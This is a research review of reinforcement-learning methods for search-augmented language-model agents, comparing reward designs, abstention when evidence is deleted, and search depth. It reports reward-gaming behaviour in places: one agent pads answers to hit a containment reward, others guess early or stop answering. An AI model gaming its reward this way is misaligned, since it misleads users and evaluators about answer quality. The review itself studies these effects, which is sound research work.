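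Whether an agent admits that evidence is missing depends heavily on the prompt. Search-R1 abstained on 0.2% of the deleted-evidence questions with its own prompt, which never mentions declining, and on 36.6% with a prompt that permitted abstention. Its training had apparently left much of this ability in place, whereas exact-match training under the permissive prompt nearly eliminated it. This is probably because an agent learns to avoid abstaining only if it sometimes abstains during training and scores 0 for it, and Search-R1 would rarely have abstained under its own prompt.

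Search results can make it harder to notice that evidence is missing. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with and without a search tool. On average, searching raised accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% but lowered abstention accuracy by 12.8%. The harm was greatest on questions that lacked necessary context, where models searched for support that no document could provide. This comparison concerns access to search, not reinforcement learning, so some of search agents' overconfidence may come from reading passages that look relevant.

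Repeated search results may help an agent notice that evidence is missing, perhaps because they suggest there is nothing more to find. When Yang and colleagues let EchoSpec's search tool return passages the agent had already seen, in both training and testing, the rate at which the agent declined to answer after the evidence was deleted rose from 37.6% to 50.1%. However, the agent may just have become more cautious in general.

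*SeekerGym* (2026) uses 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine learning research to measure how much of the relevant information an agent gathers and, separately, how well the agent estimates what share it has gathered. The raw estimates were imperfect. Conformal calibration uses cases with known answers to turn an estimate into a range with a guaranteed level of reliability, and it made the estimates usable for deciding when to stop searching. This suggests a system could get a stopping signal from outside the agent instead of relying on training alone.

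Searching more does not by itself make an agent more likely to admit that evidence is missing. When instructed to verify its answer, the untrained 7B model abstained on 34.7% of the deleted-evidence questions, and forcing it to search at least three times left the rate at 32.1%. Raising the search limit from four to eight did increase abstention, from 37.6% to 43.6%, for the EchoSpec agent, whose training examples of abstention all contained at least three searches. *DoGBench* cites the CaRT study, in which models sometimes decided when to stop based on the number of turns rather than whether they had found a decisive fact.

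### The same loss outside search

Models trained without a search engine also lose the habit of declining to answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), a different group from the one behind DeepDiver, trained four models on competition mathematics using PPO. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Ordinary training cut refusals of unanswerable questions, in some cases by 80% or more. Afterwards, the four models refused 0% to 2% of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems.

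Shi, Zhao and Song made such problems by altering real ones, for example by deleting a condition. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive positive integers beginning with 1. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. Without the condition that the list begins with 1, 21 and 37 also fit. After ordinary training, a model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

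The remedy was to replace 10% of the training questions with unanswerable ones and give a reward of 1 for refusing them. Refusing an answerable question still scored 0. On the altered mathematics problems, the refusal rate after training was 90% instead of 2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 75% instead of 0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The rate for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model went only from 0% to 1%.

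The training did modest harm to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost five points on a set of school mathematics problems, seven on a set of 40 competition problems, and none on a third set. Faulty training questions may explain some of the loss. In a manual check, about 13% of the alterations had failed to produce a valid unanswerable question, so training sometimes rewarded the model for refusing a question that had an answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training a model to refuse unanswerable questions did not harm its other abilities.

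The effect also seemed to carry over to factual questions. The same Qwen model refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after ordinary training. But the answerable questions in the study were nearly all mathematical. A model that had learned to refuse almost any factual question would do just as well on this set, so the test needs answerable factual questions as a control, just as the deletion test uses the intact corpus.

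### Rewarding agents for declining

Search agents are harder to train this way because the same question can be answerable in one rollout and not in another, depending on what the agent retrieves. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang and colleagues first tried simpler methods. When they added refusals to the cold-start examples, the agent's refusal rate was 11–13%, whether refusals made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples. Adding unanswerable questions to the reinforcement learning had erratic effects. With 30% unanswerable questions, an agent trained without a cold start refused 52.2% of the test questions, while one trained after a cold start refused 1.8%.

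They interpret the 1.8% as stubborn overconfidence. But the test questions come from ordinary sets with reference answers, so an agent that had learned to refuse only unanswerable questions would also have a low rate here. The agent trained with unanswerable questions was slightly more accurate than one trained without them (55.7% versus 54.4%).

Their own method, AWA-RL, sets the reward for declining separately for each question. They first measure how often an ordinary search agent gets the question right. If that share is p, with a minimum of 0.05, the reward for declining starts at

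1 − p^γ

where γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. They call it the courage factor, because a lower value makes declining less attractive. A right answer still earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With γ = 1, declining is the better choice on questions that the ordinary agent gets right less than half the time. With γ = 0.2, the dividing line drops to about 25%. These lines describe an average rollout. If the agent happens to find good evidence for a hard question, its chance of being right rises and it should answer.

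The method then adjusts the reward for declining during training, lowering it if the agent declines more often than the estimates imply it should and raising it if the agent declines too rarely. This guards against what Zhang and colleagues saw with a fixed reward, when an agent without a cold start declined nearly everything. The agent also earns a reward for citing the documents that the answer requires, which encourages it to search rather than decline immediately.

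The table converts their averages over three multi-hop sets into results per 1,000 questions, for agents with a cold start.

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 436 | 12 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 488 | 273 | 239 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 529 | 279 | 192 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 469 | 193 | 338 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 484 | 210 | 306 |

With γ = 0.2, the agent gave 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones. Precision, the share of its answers that were right, rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. A fixed reward of 0.2 removed about as many wrong answers but also removed 64 right ones. AWA-RL's advantage is less clear for more cautious agents. With γ = 0.5, the agent gave 15 more right answers than with a fixed reward of 0.4, but also 17 more wrong ones.

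These results show that an agent can learn to decline questions it would probably get wrong, but not that it can tell when evidence is missing. Zhang and colleagues removed every training question on which all the trial rollouts failed, which would exclude most questions whose evidence isn't in the corpus.

When Yang and colleagues ran an AWA-RL agent on half of their deleted-evidence questions, it never abstained, although its prompt offers "not enough information" as an answer. It guessed wrongly on 26.8% of them. On another 59.6%, the rollout ended when it asked for a fifth search, one more than the limit. With a limit of eight, it still abstained on only about 0.5% of the questions, so the short limit was not the main problem. On the standard sets, it abstained on at most 1.1% of questions, which is far below the 19% in Zhang and colleagues' own tests with γ = 0.2 and closer to their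 1.2% for an agent with no reward for abstaining. The difference between the two groups' results could come from the search set-up or the version of the agent. Until someone explains it, the agent's failure to abstain on the deleted-evidence questions is weak evidence against the method.

### Over-abstention and the need for a control

EchoSpec's second stage trains directly on corpora with deleted evidence, where abstaining receives the full reward of 1 and a wrong answer receives a penalty of λ. Under standard GRPO, Yang and colleagues had seen abstention on 61–79% of answerable questions. To avoid this, they subtracted the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

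An agent that abstains too much still scores well if it is tested only with the evidence deleted, so the table also shows how often each agent abstains when the evidence is intact. MADAM-RAG is an existing defence in which several copies of a model debate the retrieved documents. Here it is applied to the untrained 7B model.

| Agent | Abstained, evidence deleted | Abstained, evidence intact |
|---|---|---|
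| Search-R1, prompt permitting abstention | 36.6% | 30.2% |
| EchoSpec, Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| EchoSpec, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% | 25.0% |
| MADAM-RAG | 84.4% | 76% |

MADAM-RAG abstains most often when evidence is deleted, but only because it abstains on most questions. EchoSpec's Qwen agent has a gap of about ten points, hardly better than the untrained models, and it abstains less on deleted evidence than the untrained 7B model did. Its Llama agent has a gap of more than 27 points, but that result comes from a single run.

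The refusals fall mostly on hard questions. On the seven usual question sets, the Qwen agent declined about a quarter of the questions. Search-R1 got 78% of those wrong, so declining them gave up a right answer roughly one time in five. This is close to the behavior the reward encourages, because when the agent hasn't retrieved the evidence, answering is worthwhile only above 29% confidence. Overall, the Qwen agent had higher precision than Search-R1 (47.1% versus 38.4%) but lower exact match (34.9% versus 38.4%).

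The penalty for wrong answers may matter less than the reward for abstaining when the evidence is missing. In runs without the cold start, Yang and colleagues set the penalty λ to 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The model abstained on 31%, 41%, 42% and 45% of questions whose evidence had been deleted, while accuracy on the intact corpus fell from 24.7% to 20.9% at the higher values. Even with no penalty, the abstention rate was far above the 1.4% that exact-match training produced on answerable questions. Another such run with λ = 0.1 reached only 32.5%, so the differences between neighbouring values of λ could be noise.

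### Unanswerable questions with no credit for declining

Missing evidence in the training data can also teach an agent to search less. In *Search-RSI*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions about images by searching a fixed index. One training scheme added 1,240 new questions every 20 steps without adding documents to the index. In a pilot, 29% of such questions lacked at least one piece of supporting evidence. The agents received no reward for declining to answer.

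As these questions accumulated, the 9B agent began to stop early. Its tool calls peaked at step 80 and then fell. Between steps 100 and 200, its average response length fell from 2,800 to 2,550 tokens. By the end, 41% of the failures during training were on questions with missing evidence. An agent trained on a fixed pool of the same final size, where about 95% of the questions had all their evidence, wrote slightly longer responses over the same period.

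In one example, the agent was given a picture of a stadium and had to find where the firm that designed it was founded. It recognized the Allianz Arena in Munich, assumed the architects were local and answered Munich without looking them up. An agent trained with the missing evidence added to the index found the architects, Herzog & de Meuron, and answered Basel.

Lv and colleagues attribute the early stopping to the agent being penalised no more for it than for a correct search for a fact that isn't there. This removes the incentive to search, but it doesn't fully explain why the agent learned to stop. When every rollout fails, the answer rewards give GRPO no training signal, so something else has to favour the shorter rollouts. It could be the separate reward for correct formatting, which a short rollout may be more likely to earn. It could also be that an early guess is occasionally right,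 while an honest search for missing evidence never earns the answer reward.

The effect on accuracy was small. The agent that stopped early averaged 58.7% over six test sets, compared with 58.9% for the agent trained on the fixed pool. Lv and colleagues' full method reached 69.1%. They attribute only 3.4 points of that gain to making the evidence available and the rest to choosing more useful questions.

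The same pressure may exist in ordinary academic training, because the usual Wikipedia corpus also lacks some of the evidence that Zhao and colleagues looked for.

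## The same agent trained under different rewards

Many of the comparisons so far are between agents that differ in several ways at once. Some researchers have instead trained the same model several times and changed only the reward, which makes it easier to tell what the reward teaches. They have varied how the final answer is scored, added small rewards for format or retrieval, given credit for individual searches, and penalized searching.

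### Exact match and F1 on a small model

Jayadas and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on MuSiQue with GRPO under three outcome rewards: exact match, token F1, and F1 with a format floor. The floor gives a completely wrong answer 0.1 instead of 0 if the rollout follows the required format. They trained each version with three random seeds, which change the question order and rollout sampling. Some runs lasted longer than others, so the fairest comparison uses each run's best checkpoint up to step 180. The table gives exact match averaged over the seven usual question sets, on which the untrained model scored 0.092.

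| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| F1 with format floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

The exact-match reward came last at all three seeds, even though the table reports exact-match scores. If the rewards were equally good, a reward named in advance would have a 1 in 27 (3.7%) chance of coming last every time. The researchers had singled out exact match as the standard recipe but had not predicted that it would lose. The chance that one of the three rewards, whichever it was, would come last every time would be 11%.

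They also chose each checkpoint using the same questions on which they report its score. They estimate that only the gap at seed 44 is clearly too large for this selection to explain. The exact-match run at that seed improved later, reaching 0.318 by step 310, when the F1 run had reached 0.352. Part of the gap may therefore be because agents trained on exact match improve more slowly at first.

Much of the deficit comes from rollouts that never reached an answer. On the four multi-hop sets, 22.8% of the exact-match agents' rollouts ended this way, compared with 12.7% under F1 and 5.0% with the format floor. All three kinds of agent did best in rollouts that finished after two searches, where accuracy was 38.6% for exact match, 37.8% for F1 and 34.1% with the floor. If the exact-match agents had finished as often as the F1 agents, with no change in their accuracy on finished rollouts, their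 score would have risen by about 13%, from 0.271 to 0.306, which would close the gap. This calculation is rough because it applies the multi-hop rates to all seven sets and assumes that the unfinished questions were no harder than the rest.

The rewards help explain why the agents differ in how often they finish. Under exact match, a wrong answer earns no more reward than hitting the token cap. F1's partial credit and the format floor both give the agent more reason to finish. The rewards also changed how much the agents searched. In the longest runs, the F1 agent went from 6.6 tool calls per question to 3.4, while the exact-match agent ended at 6.2, close to where it began.

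Jayadas and colleagues suggest that exact match also gives a weak training signal. Early in training, only about 5% of rollouts matched the reference exactly, so most groups of five contained only failures. Exact match gives all failures the same score, while F1 can often rank them. The exact-match runs did have the smallest updates at every seed, but the researchers did not log how often all the rewards in a group were equal. Larger groups might solve the problem as well as a different reward.

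### When agents stop answering

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking with larger models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and 7B with PPO, using a prompt that does not ask for reasoning before each action. The 7B agent averaged 0.422 exact match when trained on exact match and 0.391 when trained on F1. Its F1 score was also lower after training on F1 (0.471) than after training on exact match (0.496).

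The F1 runs developed a problem the paper calls answer avoidance. The training score dropped sharply when the agent stopped giving final answers, while the accuracy of the answers it did give stayed fairly stable. To prevent this, a revised F1 reward subtracted 0.1 if the rollout contained no answer and another 0.1 if it contained no search. With these penalties, the 7B score rose to 0.429 and the 3B score from 0.288 to 0.321, compared with 0.297 for the 3B agent trained on exact match. The paper did not test the same penalties with exact match, so it isn't clear that F1 is the better reward when both include them.

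Their explanation is that a missing answer earns the same 0 as a wrong one, so the agent avoids the effort of answering. But exact match does the same, and F1 should encourage answering more because it gives an imperfect answer a better chance of some credit. Something else must have made the F1 runs collapse. It could have been chance, since there is only one score per reward and model, although the 3B model showed the same pattern.

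A third experiment, by Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, again favoured F1. The table compares the three set-ups.

| | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B | Qwen2.5-7B in R1-Searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | GRPO | PPO | Reinforce++ |
| Training questions | MuSiQue | NQ and HotpotQA | Harder questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA |
| Wrong answer under exact match | 0 | 0 | −1 |
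| Extra penalty for bad format | None | None | −2 |
| Better reward | F1 | Exact match | F1 |

Song and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. The agent trained on F1 averaged 60.6% over three question sets, and the one trained on exact match averaged 39.7%. They were close on HotpotQA, at 65.4% and 62.0%. The gap came mainly from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the exact-match agent scored only 29.0%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.6% on that set without searching, so something probably went wrong in the exact-match run that a weaker training signal doesn't fully explain.

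The rankings may differ because some agents answered correctly more often during training than others. F1 worked better than exact match with a 0.8B model that rarely produced an exact match, and in R1-Searcher, where an untrained 7B model had needed at least ten attempts to answer each training question. Exact match worked better with larger models and more ordinary questions, though its advantage was smaller at 3B than at 7B. When right answers are common, partial credit adds little information and can reward imprecision. In Xu and colleagues' runs, answers were about 18% longer under F1 than under exact match.

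This doesn't explain answer avoidance, because the plain F1 reward in the 0.8B experiment also had no penalty for a missing answer, and its agents learned to finish more often. Nobody has identified what triggers the collapse.

Song and colleagues also tried rewarding any answer that contained the reference answer. The agent learned to pad its answers with extra information, which made them more likely to include the reference answer.

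### Rewards for format, retrieval and searching at all

*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the Search-R1 researchers, added smaller rewards to exact match. A wrong answer earned 0.2 if the rollout followed the required format, and a right answer lost 0.2 if the rollout didn't. For 7B models, both amounts were 0.4.

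The 3B base model benefited most from the format reward. Its average exact match under PPO rose from 0.303 to 0.389, almost entirely because it got better at multi-hop questions. Its score rose from 0.088 to 0.323 on Bamboogle and from 0.049 to 0.150 on MuSiQue, but only from 0.406 to 0.428 on NQ. Without the format reward, the agent had probably searched only once. Xu and colleagues' 3B agents had similarly low multi-hop scores when trained on exact match alone, and they always searched exactly once.

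Across three model sizes, two algorithms, and base and instruction-tuned versions, adding a format reward raised the average score in eight of twelve comparisons and lowered it in four, including under both algorithms for the instruction-tuned 7B model. These results are more mixed than Jin and colleagues' conclusion that a format reward consistently helps, especially for base models. Instruction-tuned models have less to gain because they already follow formats fairly well. Too large a format reward also hurt the final score.

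Next, they added a reward of 0.1 for a wrong answer if its format was right and the retrieved text contained the reference answer. This retrieval reward lowered the average in three of four comparisons.

| Model and algorithm | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

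They think the reward for a right answer already encourages good queries. The bonus may also do harm, because it goes only to rollouts that retrieved the answer but still answered wrongly, which slightly weakens the incentive to read the passages carefully. This fits Wang and colleagues' DeSA results, in which rewarding retrieval helped in a separate stage of training but not alongside the answer reward.

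Some models need a reward just to start searching. R1-Searcher begins with a short stage on 350 questions in which a rollout earns 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct formatting, regardless of its answer. Training then continues without the search reward. When Song and colleagues left out this stage, Llama-3.1-8B answered without searching.

### Credit for individual searches

With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every search in a rollout the same credit. Zhao and colleagues compared Search-R1 with three methods designed to distinguish useful steps from useless ones. They used the same code, 9,000 training questions and corpus for all four, after restoring the corpus's missing documents.

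*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which compares actions that different rollouts took from the same state. In the paper's shopping example, one rollout opens the wrong product from a page of results, goes back, then opens the right one and succeeds. Another moves to the next page and fails. All three choices started from the same page, so GiGPO can rank them, with the right product first and the next page last. It adds this comparison to GRPO's usual advantage for the whole rollout. For search agents, Zhao and colleagues matched states by how similar their text was.

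IGPO rewards each search for the information it adds. Wang et al., in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, a different group from the one behind DeSA, measure this by how much more likely the model thinks the reference answer is after reading the results:

reward for turn t = log(probability after turn t) − log(probability before turn t)

If a search raises the probability from 2% to 10%, it earns a reward of log 5, or about 1.6. IGPO scores the final answer separately, with F1.

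Tree-GRPO starts new rollouts from the middle of existing ones. The branches share their first few searches, so a difference in their final rewards comes from what happened after the split. Each branch's advantage is the sum of two comparisons, one with the other branches of its tree and one with every rollout for the question.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on 4,125 test questions. The last column covers Zhao and colleagues' other training runs, which had the same turn budget but a different model, prompt format, batch size or dataset.

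| Method | Exact match | Average search turns | Lowest and highest average in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 49.5% | 1.72 | 1.63–3.00 |
| GiGPO | 47.2% | 1.62 | 1.31–2.14 |
| IGPO | 49.1% | 2.99 | 1.00–3.00 |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.6% | 2.07 | 1.59–3.00 |

None of the three clearly improves on the simple outcome reward, which had the highest average score in three of the five combinations of model and prompt format. GiGPO did much better in its original tests, where a 7B model trained with it had a 90.8% success rate in a household simulation, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. But most states in that simulation recur across rollouts, while search agents that have read different passages are seldom in the same state.

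Zhao and colleagues attribute GiGPO's short searches to its discount. GiGPO multiplies the final reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step between an action and the end of the rollout. Suppose eight rollouts all answer correctly, four after one search and four after three. Their rewards are equal, so plain GRPO gives all eight an advantage of zero. In GiGPO with γ = 0.9, the first query has a value of 0.9 in the short rollouts and 0.9³ = 0.729 in the long ones. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these values into advantages of +1 and −1. The advantages are the same with γ = 0.99, because the division removes the size of the discount. If some rollouts fail, the difference between success and failure affects the advantages much more than the number of searches does, so the pressure to search less is strongest on questions that the agent already answers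 reliably.

An information reward can make a search worthwhile even if the search doesn't change the answer. Suppose the agent would answer correctly anyway, and one more passage raises the probability of that answer from 50% to 90%. Exact match gives no extra reward for the passage, but IGPO gives log 1.8, or about 0.6. The agent also receives information rewards when its final answer is wrong, and Zhao and colleagues argue that these then dominate the update and lead to too much searching. *CIGPO* (2026) measured a similar reward in about 4,000 rollouts. Rollouts that ended in a format error gained more information on average than those that ended in a well-formatted wrong answer (2.97 versus 2.10) and used more turns (2.0 versus 1.3).

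However, IGPO rewards what each search adds, not the number of searches. Because it subtracts the average gain, a search with a below-average gain counts against the agent. This may be why the effect on search depth is so unreliable. The Qwen3-8B agent averaged 2.99 turns at the default batch size but only about 1.5 at each of four larger ones. The Qwen2.5-7B-Base agent averaged exactly one turn, and its score fell to 29.7%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a base model's probabilities are too noisy to guide training.

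The comparison is also less direct for IGPO than for the other methods, because IGPO scores the final answer with F1 while Search-R1 uses exact match. Learning rates differed between methods as well, to keep training from collapsing.

Training can reward information without changing which policy is best. *TIPS* (Xie et al.) does this with potential-based reward shaping, in which each state has a value and each step earns the change in that value. If the end of every rollout has the same value, the extra rewards add up to a constant for the question, so a longer search can't increase their total. *TIPS* bases the values on the probability that a separate teacher model assigns to the right answer. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised average exact match by 11.8% relative to PPO.

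### Penalties on searching

A designer can also penalize searches. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first trained an agent with only an outcome reward. By about step 50 the agent was searching in nearly every rollout, and eventually about half of its searches came after it had enough evidence. A fixed penalty on search calls reduced the number of searches but lowered accuracy, and training collapsed around step 250.

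They attribute the collapse to the penalty discouraging necessary searches. GRPO can make this worse on hard questions, where the agent most needs to search. If every rollout fails, their rewards differ only in the penalty, and GRPO amplifies that difference when it divides by the standard deviation.

SAAS tries to penalize only unnecessary searches. For each question, it collects one group of rollouts with the search tool and another without it. If at least two of the rollouts without the tool are correct, every search on that question carries a penalty. If none of them is correct but some with the tool are, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the smallest number that produced a right answer. In other cases there is no penalty. Even when a penalty applies, SAAS only penalizes rollouts whose answers are completely right. The penalties begin only after the agent has trained on F1 alone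 until its validation score stops improving.

During the second stage, the 3B agent's average number of searches fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0, while F1 dipped slightly and then held steady. The table gives results on the seven usual sets, with a language model judging the answers.

| Agent, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 |
| HiPRAG, an earlier method that penalizes unnecessary searches | 43.6% | 1.89 |
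| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 |
| SAAS with penalties from the start | 40.9% | 0.95 |
| SAAS with the need for search judged once, before training | 42.8% | 1.07 |

The timing of the penalties made the largest difference, apparently because the agent has to learn to search effectively before it can learn which searches to skip. With the 7B model, SAAS made fewer than half as many searches as HiPRAG (0.97 versus 2.19) but was slightly less accurate (48.7% versus 49.8%).

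This efficiency may make agents less careful. A search that confirms an answer goes beyond the minimum needed to find it, so SAAS penalizes cross-checking as well as wasted searches. It also penalizes every search on a question if two rollouts answer correctly without the tool, even if both were lucky guesses. The tests used ordinary Wikipedia passages without planted false claims, so they would not show whether an agent trained this way is easier to mislead.

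### How much of search depth comes from the reward

SAAS shows that a designer can substantially reduce the number of searches. GiGPO's discount kept the average close to 1.5 turns in most runs, despite changes to the model, batch size and data. But a reward that affects searching only indirectly, like IGPO's, can produce very different search depths in different runs.

With a plain outcome reward, how often the agent searches depends heavily on the rest of its training. Xu and colleagues trained the 7B model with three algorithms, using exact match as the reward. One of the three was REINFORCE, an older, simpler method without a critic.

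| Algorithm | Exact match | Searches, single-hop questions | Searches, multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.437 | 1.02 | 1.68 |
| GRPO | 0.433 | 1.03 | 1.84 |
| PPO | 0.422 | 1.96 | 1.98 |

The REINFORCE and GRPO agents learned to search about once for questions that needed one fact and closer to twice for questions that required linking several. The reward has no term for searching, so this is good evidence that agents can learn on their own how much searching a question needs. The PPO agent searched about twice on every question, and the 3B agents searched once on every question under all three algorithms. The training questions also matter, since Song and colleagues' agent searched less under the same reward when they replaced their hardest questions with easier ones.

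An outcome reward can teach an agent to run a second search when it needs one, but it gives the agent no direct reason to skip an unnecessary one.

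## Training on a fixed corpus, the live web or a simulated search engine

An agent rewarded only for its final answer learns from experience how useful its search tool is, so the same reward can teach different habits with different tools. Most academic agents train on a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Some train on the live web, and others on search results generated by a language model.

### One model, four search engines

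In their follow-up to Search-R1, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base four times with PPO on the 2018 Wikipedia corpus, changing only the retriever. One retriever returned random passages and another was BM25. The other two used E5 vectors, one with exact search and one with a faster approximate search that misses some of the closest matches. They then tested each agent on the seven usual tests with the retriever it had trained on.

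| Retriever | Average recall | Exact match | Search calls during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0 | 0.241 | Quickly fell away |
| BM25 | 0.176 | 0.352 | Gradually rose |
| E5, approximate | 0.261 | 0.379 | Moderate |
| E5, exact | 0.304 | 0.430 | Moderate |

These habits fit the stopping rule from the theory. Random passages never raise the chance of a right answer, so the agent should stop searching. With a working retriever, the value of the next search depends on what earlier searches found. If each search independently has probability q of returning the passage the agent needs, the nth search is the first to find it with probability q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

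| Search | Strong engine, q = 0.8 | Weak engine, q = 0.3 | Random passages, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Second | 16% | 21% | 0% |
| Third | 3% | 15% | 0% |
| Fourth | 1% | 10% | 0% |

A strong engine makes the first search more valuable and later ones less so. An agent should therefore search most when its engine is poor but not useless. The table overstates how well the weak engine performs, because if BM25 misses a passage that uses different words from the query, a similar query will probably miss it too.

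A high search count may thus reflect a poor search engine rather than a persistent agent. An agent that stops searching is not necessarily broken either. The agent that received random passages was right to stop, whereas the MultiAgent-OPD system stopped even though its retriever worked.

The scores are harder to interpret, since each depends on the retriever used in the test as well as on the training. When tested with the same retriever, the agents trained with BM25 and E5 score about the same. BM25's recall was slightly higher than exact E5's on 2WikiMultiHopQA (0.216 versus 0.198). It fell behind mainly on questions about a single fact, such as those in Natural Questions (0.216 versus 0.462).

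Training can raise an agent's score even without any useful searching. The agent trained on random passages scored 0.241, while Qwen2.5-7B averages 0.181 when it answers directly. This gain of 0.060 is about a quarter of the exact-E5 agent's gain over direct answering, though the estimate is rough because the prompts differ and Jin and colleagues report only one score per retriever. Some of the gain probably comes from learning to give short answers in the expected form and to guess when unsure.

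### How an agent trains on the live web

Zheng and colleagues trained DeepResearcher on 256 questions at a time with 16 rollouts each, so as many as 4,096 requests could arrive at once. They spread the requests over 50 servers. Search services also limit requests, for example to 200 per second, and at that rate running one search for every rollout takes about 20 seconds. The system retries failed requests and returns stored results when an agent repeats a query within a set period, such as seven days.

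Failed requests can distort training. If two rollouts for a question send the same good query and one request fails, GRPO may reinforce the query in one and discourage it in the other. Agents that search more also lose more rollouts to failures. If 2% of requests fail and each failure ruins the rollout, an agent that makes two requests per rollout loses 4% of its rollouts and an agent that makes ten loses 18%. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WebSailor-V2*, warn that such failures contaminate the training data and degrade what the agent learns.

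DeepResearcher chooses which pages to open from the titles, addresses and snippets of about ten search results. A separate reading agent then goes through each chosen page in segments from the top. It notes whatever is relevant to the query and decides after each segment whether to continue. If the first segments are mostly irrelevant, it skips the rest of the page. DeepResearcher receives only these notes, so the reading agent filters out some of the noise.

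### DeepResearcher's lead over locally trained agents

Zheng and colleagues report that DeepResearcher scores up to 7.2 points higher than agents trained on a local corpus. The table compares it with the best of those agents on each question set, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers.

| Question set | DeepResearcher | Best locally trained agent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 61.9% | 60.0% | 1.9 |
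| TriviaQA | 85.0% | 79.1% | 5.9 |
| PopQA | 52.7% | 47.0% | 5.7 |
| HotpotQA | 64.3% | 63.0% | 1.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 66.6% | 65.8% | 0.8 |
| MuSiQue | 29.3% | 28.3% | 1.0 |
| Bamboogle | 72.8% | 65.6% | 7.2 |

The 7.2-point gap on Bamboogle amounts to nine of its 125 questions. On four of the other sets the gap is below two points, which could easily be chance with 512 questions per set. A Search-R1 agent beat DeepResearcher on NQ and HotpotQA when measured by token F1.

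The agents differ in much more than where they trained. DeepResearcher trained on 80,000 questions, three quarters of them multi-hop, chosen so that the model couldn't easily answer them from memory. Its limit on tool calls was higher than Search-R1's default, and it used a separate reading agent and an F1 reward instead of exact match.

The agents also searched different collections during the test, the whole web for DeepResearcher and a copy of Wikipedia for the Search-R1 agents. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters. They tested Search-o1, a prompted agent without search training, in both settings. Web access raised its Bamboogle score from 38.4% to 53.6%, a gain of 15.2 points, which is as large as DeepResearcher's lead over the better Search-R1 agent on the same questions.

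R1-Searcher did worse than DeepResearcher even with web access, and Zheng and colleagues argue from this that training on the web must matter. But they restricted R1-Searcher's queries to English Wikipedia and gave it summaries of the first three pages. They also note that Bamboogle requires some knowledge from outside Wikipedia, which R1-Searcher could not reach.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SearchGym*, got a different result when they compared two versions of an agent called ASearcher, one trained locally and one trained on the web. The local version averaged 56.6% on the seven usual sets and the web version 54.6%. The agents searched a Wikipedia copy in this test, which favours local training, so the comparison doesn't settle the question either.

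### DeepDiver's four behaviours

Accuracy is a poor measure of how an agent handles conflicting or unreliable pages. Shi and colleagues, who trained DeepDiver on the live web, describe four behaviours that such pages should encourage: gathering evidence to fill gaps, resolving conflicts between sources, verifying facts while filtering out noise, and correcting earlier reasoning. They had GPT-4o count the last three in rollouts from three agents, leaving out evidence gathering because they considered it too basic.

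The table gives the average number of occurrences per rollout. WebPuzzle is the paper's own question set, translated here into English, and FRAMES is a multi-hop question set based on Wikipedia.

| Measure | Agent | WebPuzzle | Bamboogle | FRAMES | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting itself | R1-Searcher | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| | DeepResearcher | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| | DeepDiver | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
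| Resolving conflicts | R1-Searcher | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | DeepResearcher | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| | DeepDiver | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Verifying and filtering | R1-Searcher | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| | DeepResearcher | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| | DeepDiver | 1.72 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.54 |
| Queries sent | R1-Searcher | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| | DeepResearcher | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
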